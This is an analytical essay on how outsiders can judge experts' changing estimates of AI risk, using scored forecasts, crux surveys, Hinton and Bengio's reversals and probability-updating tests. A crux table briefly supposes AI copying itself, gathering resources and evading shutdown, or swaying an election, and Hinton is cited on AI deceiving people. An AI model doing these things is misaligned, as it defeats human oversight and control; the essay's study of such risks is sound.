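In a stricter procedure, the outsider first lists what became known and when, preferably before reading the expert's own explanation, so that the list isn't limited to what the expert chose to mention. The outsider then checks how surprising each item was, using forecasts written beforehand. A result that an expert fully expected can't justify a reversal, because the expert's earlier view already allowed for it. The item must also bear on the claim that changed. A model that writes better code is good evidence about programmers' jobs but much weaker evidence about extinction. If the item caused the change, the people closest to it should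 have changed their views first.

### Measuring surprise with earlier forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. It rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

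By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. Three of the outcomes were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

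| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Score reached on MATH** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **Score reached on MMLU** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score reached on QuALITY** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. If the two groups are treated as rival theories of AI progress, the likelihood ratio for a typical row, a little under 3 to 1 in the experts' favor, is a fairer measure of the evidence than the product of all four ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to 1). The product greatly overstates the evidence because all four outcomes mostly reflect the rapid improvement of language models. Over all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both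 were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

So a superforecaster who became much more bullish on AI between 2022 and 2025 had good reason to. That is harder to say of people who already expected rapid progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, scored the forecasts that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent by the end of the year, and the best model reached 40.7 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, they forecast 88 percent and the result was 80.9. On a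 cybersecurity test, they forecast 62 percent and AI scored 82.

The writer Benjamin Todd, by contrast, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of *2026*. Most of the panel expected less. The same score therefore matched what AI Digest respondents expected but badly surprised most LEAP panelists, though both groups were informed. FrontierMath would be a poor reason for an AI Digest respondent to turn alarmist in January 2026, but a good reason for a typical LEAP panelist to do so, at least about the pace of progress.

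Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. FrontierMath scores reached 94 percent by September 2026, a level Todd had not expected until about 2030. Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued since early 2025 that AGI might be near, which are both reasons to treat the results with some caution. But Todd also reports personal forecasting failures and notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by then.

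In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the measurable parts of their scenario were arriving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. The *AI 2027* team therefore had a real shortfall to respond to when it lengthened its timelines in late 2025.

These scored forecasts can serve as the start of a dated list of evidence.

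| What became known | When | What people had forecast | Bearing on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad** | July 2025 | 9% chance (experts), 2% (superforecasters) | Indirect |
| **OpenAI raises its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons to "high"** | 2025 | 30% chance | Direct, for misuse |
| **OpenAI raises its rating of risk from models acting autonomously to "medium"** | 2025 | 65% chance | Direct, for loss of control |
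| **OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reach $30.4 billion in annualized revenue** | End of 2025 | $16 billion | Slight |
| **AI completes, 80% of the time, software tasks that take people three hours** | April 2026 | End of 2026 | Indirect |
| **OpenAI announces an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics** | September 2026 | About 2054 | Indirect |

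The last forecast is the median from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, and it now looks almost thirty years too late. Only two of the six items bear directly on danger, and AI Digest's forecasters thought one of those more likely than not. The more surprising of the two concerned people misusing AI. An expert who became more worried during this period about *loss of control* needs to cite other evidence or explain why faster progress in mathematics and software makes control harder.

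### Is a more capable AI a more dangerous one?

Skeptics object to many reversals by arguing, roughly, that winning a gold medal in mathematics shows a system is good at mathematics but is not evidence about whether it would harm anyone. The Persuasion Tournament gives this objection some support. Participants' accuracy on the resolved near-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the most accurate participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest.

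The usual reply is that capability gains remove one reason for thinking that the danger is remote. The probability of an AI catastrophe by some date is roughly

P(very powerful AI by then) × P(catastrophe, given such AI).

Suppose an outsider puts the first at 20 percent and the second at 10 percent, for a total of 2 percent. If new results raise the first to 80 percent, the total becomes 8 percent, even though the outsider has learned nothing about how such AI would behave. So the reply works for people who were calm because they thought powerful AI was far away, but not for people who already expected it and were calm for another reason.

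Many skeptics are in the second position. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. In April and May 2023, the project paired eleven people concerned about AI with eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, slightly more than the median concerned participant. If the skeptics became certain that AI would do so, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.12 percent to about 0.13 percent.

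The skeptics were less worried because of other beliefs, such as that killing everyone is very hard and that society would react to early harms. Timing still mattered to some of them, because the median skeptic did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the concerned group said 2045. One skeptic said the answer would be very different for the 22nd or 23rd century. Fast progress should change that person's view considerably, but barely affect the view of a colleague who thinks extinction is close to physically impossible.

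Participants also estimated how much particular events would change their minds. They proposed and collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would shift their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. Some of the group medians are listed below.

| If this happened by 2030 | Skeptics' estimate of catastrophe | Concerned group's estimate |
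|---|---|---|
| **Starting estimate** | 0.10% | 25% |
| **AI reaches a set milestone in coding** | 0.12% | 25% |
| **AI solves novel mathematical problems** | 0.12% | 20% |
| **Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown** | 1.0% | 25% |
| **AI deliberately sways a democratic election by itself** | 1.0% | 20% |
| **Major powers go to war** | 0.20% | 40% |

The median skeptic would barely change their odds of catastrophe if AI succeeded in mathematics or coding, but would multiply them by ten if AI were found to be able to survive and spread by itself. That is a good reason to give the security incidents involving AI agents in summer 2026 more weight than the same year's mathematical proofs.

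In the concerned group's column, the median was no higher if evaluators found those abilities than it had been at the start, partly because some members would welcome a successful early detection. Others thought the finding would mean less time to prepare. Even people who agree that an event matters can disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk, so an outsider shouldn't assume that news that sounds alarming ought to make every expert more worried.

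### Conditions stated in advance

Cruxes like these help in judging a later reversal because the expert names the evidence before knowing whether it will appear. If an expert said in 2023 that a particular event would change their position by a certain amount, and the event occurs in 2026, a change caused by fashion or a share sale would be unlikely to come at that moment and be about that size.

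Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert who is updating would follow through on such a statement half the time, while an expert with other motives would change position that month, and by that much, only 5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 10, which is much stronger evidence than the ratio of 3 in the earlier example about suspicious timing. If the named event occurs and the expert doesn't change position, or the expert changes position without any of the named events, it is less likely that the expert is updating.

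The ratio falls if the event is so dramatic that everybody reacts to it, because an imitator would then change their view in the same month as an expert responding to the evidence. The outsider can allow for this by comparing experts who had said in advance that the event would change their minds with those who had said it wouldn't. If both groups change their views equally, their advance statements didn't describe what drove them.

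The 2023 collaboration also exposed weaknesses in the method. Apart from one question about economic growth up to 2070, the most informative crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' median would have dropped from 25 to 6 percent if three of five named safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, halved their estimates. The median skeptic's estimate would not have changed. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence, which is sensible. But someone who says in advance "I will worry if my colleagues do" has committed to a kind of imitation, so their later change of mind adds little to what the colleagues have already told us.

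People also don't always know what will change their estimates. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference, yet six of the eleven lowered their estimates during those eight weeks, and three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention. Another question was about AI killing people in two incidents of increasing size. The concerned group's median was 37 percent when participants had ten minutes to think and 17 percent when they had about an hour, which meant that they first treated the incidents as bad news and later as good news.

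A vague condition makes it easy for an expert to avoid changing their view. One skeptic pointed out that AI might have the dangerous abilities in the table, but only in a very weak form ("Yes, but only barely"). Experts who make advance statements should therefore specify how strong the evidence must be, who will judge it, and how much they expect to change their view. Statements this specific are rare, so outsiders will usually have to do without one.

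### How far argument alone moves people

Experts sometimes say they changed their minds because they finally thought the arguments through. This does happen, but the experiments suggest that it rarely changes well-informed people's views quickly or by much.

At the end of the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Although the two groups had four months of discussion and a financial incentive to persuade, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments, which is partly why the institute ran the smaller collaboration. Its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and by the end both sides could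 summarize each other's case well. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's went from 25 to 20 percent.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found somewhat more change in beliefs. About 34 percent said that they or their opponent had changed their views, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. But scholars seldom abandoned their original theory.

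*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the fifteen attendees who knew only a little about the subject raised their risk estimates after the Harvard talk on extinction risk. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Ten experts are too few to show much, but the pattern makes sense because an argument is new evidence only to someone who hasn't already considered it.

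The order in which people change their views can help show why they changed. If a laboratory result causes a reversal, researchers who understand the result should change their views first and the wider public later. A persuasive book or speech should first sway people who knew little about the subject, and have little effect on specialists. A specialist who has known the arguments for ten years and then changes position in a few months has probably seen something happen, in the laboratory or among colleagues.

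The forecasting results give some reason to watch the people closest to the technology. AI experts were less surprised than superforecasters by progress up to 2025, and in Todd's review company leaders came closest. But company leaders also have the most to gain from confident predictions, and someone who foresaw AI's capabilities early can still be wrong about its dangers.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

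The two most influential reversals of 2023 came from people who had known the technology for decades. Hinton had long believed that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of many simple connections, could learn far more than critics allowed. An excerpt from a book by Robert Wright in Fortune (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that language systems worked much better when people built in no knowledge of language, though the systems still ended up with plenty of it.

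Geoffrey Hinton already believed that neural networks work before he changed his mind about AI risk in 2023. When he left Google that May, he told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He gave several reasons in interviews that spring. PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. This suggested to him that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Identical copies of a digital model can also each learn something different and then share it almost at once, which brains cannot do.

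These reasons do fairly well on the tests above. They are specific, and two of them concern recent systems, one of which Hinton could study inside Google. The tournament results confirm that progress in language models was surprising at the time. Capability was also relevant evidence in Hinton's case, because he had been calm earlier on the assumption that advanced AI was far off. The argument about sharing, however, rests on an old fact, since engineers have always been able to copy digital files. It persuaded Hinton because he came to see that fact differently. Outsiders can judge the argument for themselves, and they needn't give it extra weight because Hinton came to it late.

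The timing of Hinton's public statement had a separate cause. Google had announced PaLM about a year earlier, in April 2022, and Hinton said he left the company so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect Google. By the definitions used here, he updated first and then repositioned, in the sense that it had become easier for him to speak frankly.

Hinton's views have since shifted in both directions. In late 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, up from 10 percent. He had said that his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he gave a lower figure to allow for the opinions of people he knew. Like Kokotajlo's estimate of programmers' speed, Hinton's public figure therefore includes some of his colleagues' views. In August 2025 he sounded more hopeful, suggesting that developers might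 give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect people. That December he told CNN that he was probably more worried than two years before, because AI had advanced faster than he expected, particularly at reasoning and at deceiving people.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no early access to a company's models. He had come across the arguments about AI risk years before, including in a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but considered the problem distant. He has said that ChatGPT changed his view over the months after its release in November 2022. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he and others had thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades.

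Bengio was unusually open about the psychology of changing his mind. In an August 2023 blog post on how AI researchers confront catastrophic risks, he wrote that accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his own work, and that this is hard for people who want to see themselves as doing good. He has since said that thinking about his young grandson's future turned an abstract worry into one he felt he had to act on.

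That testimony makes the reversal more believable but harder for outsiders to learn from. If Bengio had been resisting arguments he already knew, part of the change came from dropping that resistance, and only the rest came from new evidence about AI. His alarm in 2023 is then partly a sign that his earlier calm deserved less weight than it had seemed to. Strong feelings about a grandchild could also push an estimate of the risk too high, just as pride in one's work could keep it too low. In January 2026 Bengio said he had become much more optimistic over the previous year because of his research on AI that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. His alarm could therefore ease, though the reason he gave was the promise of his own project.

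Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist when ChatGPT came out. He knew the technology about as well as they did, but he continued to argue that language models were a long way from human intelligence and that fears of extinction were misplaced. So an expert could know about the new systems without reaching Hinton and Bengio's conclusion. The evidence changed the views of people who had relied on powerful AI being far off and now thought it was near, and LeCun didn't think it was near.

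### Reasons given afterwards

Hinton and Bengio gave their reasons after they had changed their minds, and even sincere people can misremember what persuaded them. Someone swayed by how their friends felt may later find a respectable reason and honestly remember it as the cause.

Dated records help more. Because the earlier forecasts were on file, Todd could trace specific mistakes, such as not knowing in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. Without such a record, an outsider has to ask instead whether the stated reason was new when the expert changed their view.

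A signature on an open letter carries even less information, because signers don't give their own reasons. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, but Hinton didn't. One question in the letter was whether humanity should risk losing control of civilization, and much of the press treated the letter as a warning of doom.

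Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked early signatories why they had signed, and published the results that year as *Why They're Worried*. Relatively few of those they spoke to saw AI as an imminent threat to humanity's existence. Many were more troubled by how fast companies were racing to release products, and many didn't expect a pause to happen. Because their reasons varied, it is less likely that they were simply copying others. But counting every signature as an expert's conversion to fear of extinction would have recorded a change of view that many signatories had never made.

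## Testing whether the revisions follow a rational pattern

Many experts have given numerical estimates of AI risk at several dates. An outsider can test whether the revisions fit a rational pattern without knowing the experts' reasons. A rational person may revise a probability often and by a lot, but the revisions have to follow certain rules.

The tests apply to one person's forecasts of one event. A group's median can move because its membership changed, so a series of medians can fail the tests even if every member is rational.

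### The martingale property

A rational person's expected future probability equals their present one. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and it follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster is waiting for evidence E that bears on a claim H. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

The left side is the forecaster's probability today. The right side is the average of the two probabilities they might hold afterwards, each weighted by how likely it is. For example, a forecaster who puts the danger from AI at 10 percent may be waiting for a new model's safety evaluation. They see a 30 percent chance of an alarming result, which would raise their estimate to 24 percent, and a 70 percent chance of a reassuring one, which would lower it to 4 percent. The weighted average is 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 10 percent.

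The property therefore rules out revisions that the forecaster could have predicted on average. Someone who expects their estimate to average 20 percent after next year's models come out has no good reason to stay at 10 percent now.

A rational forecaster can still expect their view to move in a particular direction. The forecaster in the example will probably become less worried, but a smaller chance of a larger increase in worry balances this. Carlsmith describes the opposite case, which Katja Grace suggested. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8 percent. A mile downstream there will be a sign if the river is safe. They should be 80 percent confident that they will see no sign and become more worried, but their risk would then rise only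 to 10 percent.

Many people think AGI is likely to arrive and will probably turn out fine. They should expect to worry a little more as AGI gets closer. But if one of them jumps to a 50 percent chance of it turning out badly when powerful AI arrives when they expected it to, either the old estimate or the new one was probably wrong.

### The limit on large revisions

The same property limits how likely a large revision can be. If a rational forecaster starts at probability p, the chance that they will ever reach a higher probability c is at most p/c. Even if the forecaster stops revising as soon as they reach c, their average final probability must still be p. The cases in which they reach c contribute at least c times the chance of reaching it to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero, so c times that chance can't exceed p.

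Someone at 5 percent should therefore give at most a 1 in 6 chance of ever reaching 30 percent. The median skeptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration finished at 0.12 percent, and should have given at most a 1 in 42 chance of ever reaching 5 percent. Carlsmith points out that the same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99 percent should give at most a 1 percent chance of ever dropping to 99 percent.

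When an expert goes from 5 to 30 percent, the evidence may have been surprising, the 5 may have been too low, or the 30 may be too high. A rational forecaster who starts at 5 percent should reach 30 percent at most one time in six, so a single move of this size is weak evidence of a mistake. A move from 0.1 to 10 percent is much more suspicious because it should happen at most one time in a hundred.

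Suppose that a hundred experts all start at 5 percent and all reach 30 percent after reading the same laboratory report. If the report was alarming enough to move one of them, it would move the others too, so the chance of all hundred moving can be as high as the chance of one moving, which is one in six. The hundred revisions should therefore be counted as one surprising event. Counting them as a hundred independent events would make them seem practically impossible for rational experts.

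If one forecaster gives 5 percent to each of a hundred unrelated events, at most about 17 of those forecasts should ever reach 30 percent. If 50 do, the forecaster is making a systematic error. But forecasts about AI risk are nearly all about the same few events, so a whole field's reversal gives an outsider far less data for this test than the number of experts suggests.

### Movement and uncertainty

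The p/c bound uses only the starting point and the highest point. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that uses every revision in between. The test rests on the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something and becoming more certain.

They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent (0.25) and falls to zero when the person is sure either way. For a rational person, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

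(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster knows 2p − 1 before the evidence arrives, and p − q averages zero by the martingale property, so the whole expression averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two fair coin tosses, one after the other, and estimates the chance that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Estimated chance of two heads | Movement |
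|---|---|---|
| **Heads, heads** | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| **Heads, tails** | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| **Tails, heads** | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| **Tails, tails** | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. That equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, which falls to zero by the end.

Suppose an invented expert estimates the risk from AI at 5, 20, 10 and then 30 percent. The changes are 15, −10 and 20 points, so movement is 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.0725. Uncertainty has risen from 0.0475 to 0.21. The expert has moved a good deal and ended up less sure, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts on average.

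But one short series proves little, because the rule holds only on average. The person watching the coins also becomes less certain whenever the first toss is heads, without making any mistake. Starting from 5 percent, a rational forecaster should expect total movement of 0.0475 by the time the answer is known. Since movement can't be negative, it could still reach 0.0725 in up to about two cases out of three. By the same reasoning, we could reject rationality with 95 percent confidence only if movement reached 0.95. For a forecaster who starts at 50 percent, Augenblick and Rabin's best proven threshold is about 2.07, which would take more than fifty swings of 20 points each.

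They also show that no single series of estimates can fail the test for moving too little. They imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and an observer who gives him a 50 percent chance of winning. Each day without a gaffe raises that estimate slightly. If he never makes one, the estimate rises from 50 to 100 percent in tiny steps without ever falling, and the observer is rational throughout.

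Frequent small revisions can be rational. Kwa calculates in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a forecaster who starts at 50 percent and moves one point at a time will need 2,500 steps, on average, to reach certainty. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. The result depends heavily on how the evidence arrives. One reply described a catastrophe that could come without warning at any time in those ten years, in which case the probability would change by only about a tenth of a point in a typical week.

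#### What the test found among forecasters

The test becomes useful when there are many series of forecasts to combine. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to almost 600,000 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The estimates moved 20 percent more than the volunteers' reduction in uncertainty justified. Among people who made more estimates than average, those whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year usually showed the same pattern in the second half (a correlation of 0.71).

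Careless reporting could produce the same result, since random errors in stated probabilities make forecasts move more without reflecting any new knowledge. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the errors would have to be implausibly large, typically about 13 points for a forecaster at 50 percent. But the organizers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so experts with more at stake might do better. Prices on a large sports-betting market moved less than 5 percent more than they should have, and the excess fell to about 1 percent once the researchers removed very small trades.

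So some excess movement is normal even on subjects where nobody has much to gain from a particular answer. An AI expert whose estimates swing back and forth may just share this ordinary human weakness, and an outsider shouldn't assume that fashion or strategy explains the changes.

Estimates of extinction risk are mostly well below 50 percent, and in that range (2p − 1)(p − q) is positive whenever the estimate rises. An expert who started too low and is slowly correcting the mistake will therefore show "excess movement", just like one who overreacts to news. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations confirm that their test is bad at detecting a wrong starting point. When they simulated sets of 100 series that began at 60 percent but should have begun at 50, a simple check for average drift detected the error 52 percent of the time. The movement test detected it 6 percent of the time, which is about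 its false-alarm rate.

### Why dates need a stated spread

AI forecasters often give a date instead of a probability, and the tests above don't apply to dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person. To judge the series, an outsider has to know how uncertain the forecaster was. They can calculate that uncertainty from a probability p, as p(1 − p), but not from a date. The corresponding rule for expected values is that expected movement equals the expected reduction in *variance*, the average squared distance the forecaster expects between the forecast and the outcome.

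For example, suppose two forecasters both move their expected date for AGI from 2030 to 2033 and then to 2029. For each, movement is 3² + 4², or 25 squared years. If the first forecaster began with a standard deviation of ten years, the variance was 100, and movement of 25 is modest. If the second began with a standard deviation of two years, the variance was 4, and 25 is already about six times the total movement this forecaster should have expected. A newspaper that reported only the dates would not show this difference.

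Most published timelines give a median, which needn't obey the martingale property. A forecaster might think that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The median is then about seven years away. If a year passes without AGI and nothing else changes, the median is still about seven years away, so the predicted date is now a year later. The forecaster was 90 percent sure that this would happen and made no mistake, because the other 10 percent was the chance that AGI would arrive within that year. A median date that moves a few months later each year can therefore be rational, even though it looks like repeated error.

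### The AI 2027 forecasters' revisions

The *AI 2027* forecasters have published more revisions, in more detail, than almost anyone else in the field. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the most likely year because AGI can't arrive before today but could be many decades away.

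The press mostly missed this distinction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team had moved fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now forecast superintelligence in 2034. Part of that delay came from comparing a most likely year with a median. Kokotajlo said the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 and were now "a bit longer still". According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the team's forecasting website now opens with Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's, to reduce public confusion. This suggests some readers saw the two forecasters' different estimates and thought one forecaster had changed his mind.

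The dates have since become earlier. The table shows the two forecasters' medians for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| **Around January 2026** | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| **April 2026** | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
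| **August 2026** | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of the reasons for the April revision are easier to check than others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI usually fails at it. The AI Futures Project said Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of this measure from 5.5 months to 4, largely because of METR's newer data, which anyone can look at. Kokotajlo also cut the length of task an automated coder would have to manage, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That change may well have been right, but it is harder to distinguish from the general excitement of that winter.

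The August row is also hard to interpret because part of the change since April may come from a clearer question. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters decided that their dates would assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without any government slowdown. Some had already been assuming this, although their supporting documents implied otherwise. The forecasters also admitted that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

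#### What the median leaves out

In August, the forecasters published the dates by which they thought an automated coder had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a full forecast for the first time.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo** | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| **Halstead** | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
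| **Lifland** | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are only about two years apart, but Kokotajlo's middle 80 percent covers a little more than three years, while Lifland's covers 43. Between January and April, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. If their ranges were about as wide then as they are now, the change was large relative to Kokotajlo's uncertainty and small relative to Lifland's.

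A median also doesn't describe the tails, which may matter more for policy. Lifland's median date of 2030 is compatible with a one in ten chance that automated coding would arrive within ten months and a one in ten chance that it wouldn't arrive before late 2070. A chart of medians wouldn't change if either tail doubled in length.

An outsider can avoid much of this trouble by asking for the probability of arrival by a fixed date. Halstead, for example, put the chance of an automated coder at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, after lowering the team model's estimates of 70 and nearly 90 percent. Such probabilities must obey the martingale property as long as the event's definition and the assumptions behind it stay the same.

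#### The revision of November 2026

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

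All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

The size of this revision is not suspicious. An observation with probability q can multiply the probability of any claim by at most 1/q, and here that limit was more than 25. The team had recorded beforehand how surprising such an acceleration would be, and changed its forecast when METR reported one, which fits updating on evidence well. The team also tried to work out why its model had failed, but reached no strong conclusions.

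It is less clear what an outsider should conclude from this. When a model gives a result a probability below 4 percent and it happens anyway, the model may have been too confident, or METR's estimate may be too high. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Several authors moved together, but the METR report was the biggest single influence on them, so their agreement mostly reflects one surprising result.

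Since January, Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved earlier three times in a row. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Over the longer period since *AI 2027* came out, the dates moved later and then earlier again. The record is much too short to establish a pattern, and changes in the question being forecast leave even fewer comparable revisions.

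Uncertainty can also grow as forecasters revise their views. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if timelines lengthened, because the remaining probability would spread over many more years.

### Carlsmith on predictable worry

Carlsmith thinks many people are making a mistake by violating the martingale property. They aren't very worried about AI now, but they would be if they could see the systems they already expect to exist in a few years. When those systems arrive, these people become frightened, although little has happened that they hadn't predicted.

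In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone is 80 percent sure that a future model will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent once they have used it, and otherwise at 10 percent. Their estimate today should therefore be 42 percent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10). But the future model is still abstract to them, so they imagine they would say only 20 percent after using it, which makes their estimate today 18 percent (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10).

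Carlsmith's main example is personal. A 2021 report by Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65 percent, which implies a risk of about 8 percent if such systems exist. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than an 8 percent risk would warrant when facing machines that outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith soon more than doubled the overall estimate. Under the p/c bound, the chance of doubling should have been at most one half. Carlsmith allows that new evidence might explain the change, but thinks a simple mistake may explain it better.

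The same reasoning applies to people who are waiting for a respected source before they raise their estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the argument, but would go above 1 percent if one did. If they think there is a 10 percent chance of that happening, that possibility alone should contribute at least 0.1 × 1 percent, or one in a thousand, to their estimate, so their present estimate is too low by their own standards.

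This argument is about consistency and can't show that the later, more frightened estimate is right. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying who knows their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they board. They shouldn't raise it in advance, because they have good reason to distrust their future self. With AI, Carlsmith generally trusts the future self more, since that person will have seen more. A skeptic could reasonably answer that people are easily awed by fluent machines. Carlsmith also warns against clinging to an old number to look consistent, and recommends just saying "oops" when it was wrong.

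If Carlsmith is right, a reversal towards alarm can be sincere and justified even when the latest model is no better than experts expected. The new model would prompt them to correct an old error. Their earlier calm would then have deserved less weight than it received, as seemed to be true of Bengio's.

Kokotajlo makes a related claim about the whole field, saying in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) that over the past decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". He concedes that some people, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were too bullish, but considers them a small minority. The scored forecasts of AI progress mostly support him on capabilities, but they don't show that moderates have been too calm about extinction, because no one has been able to score forecasts of it.

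### Telling underreaction from fashion

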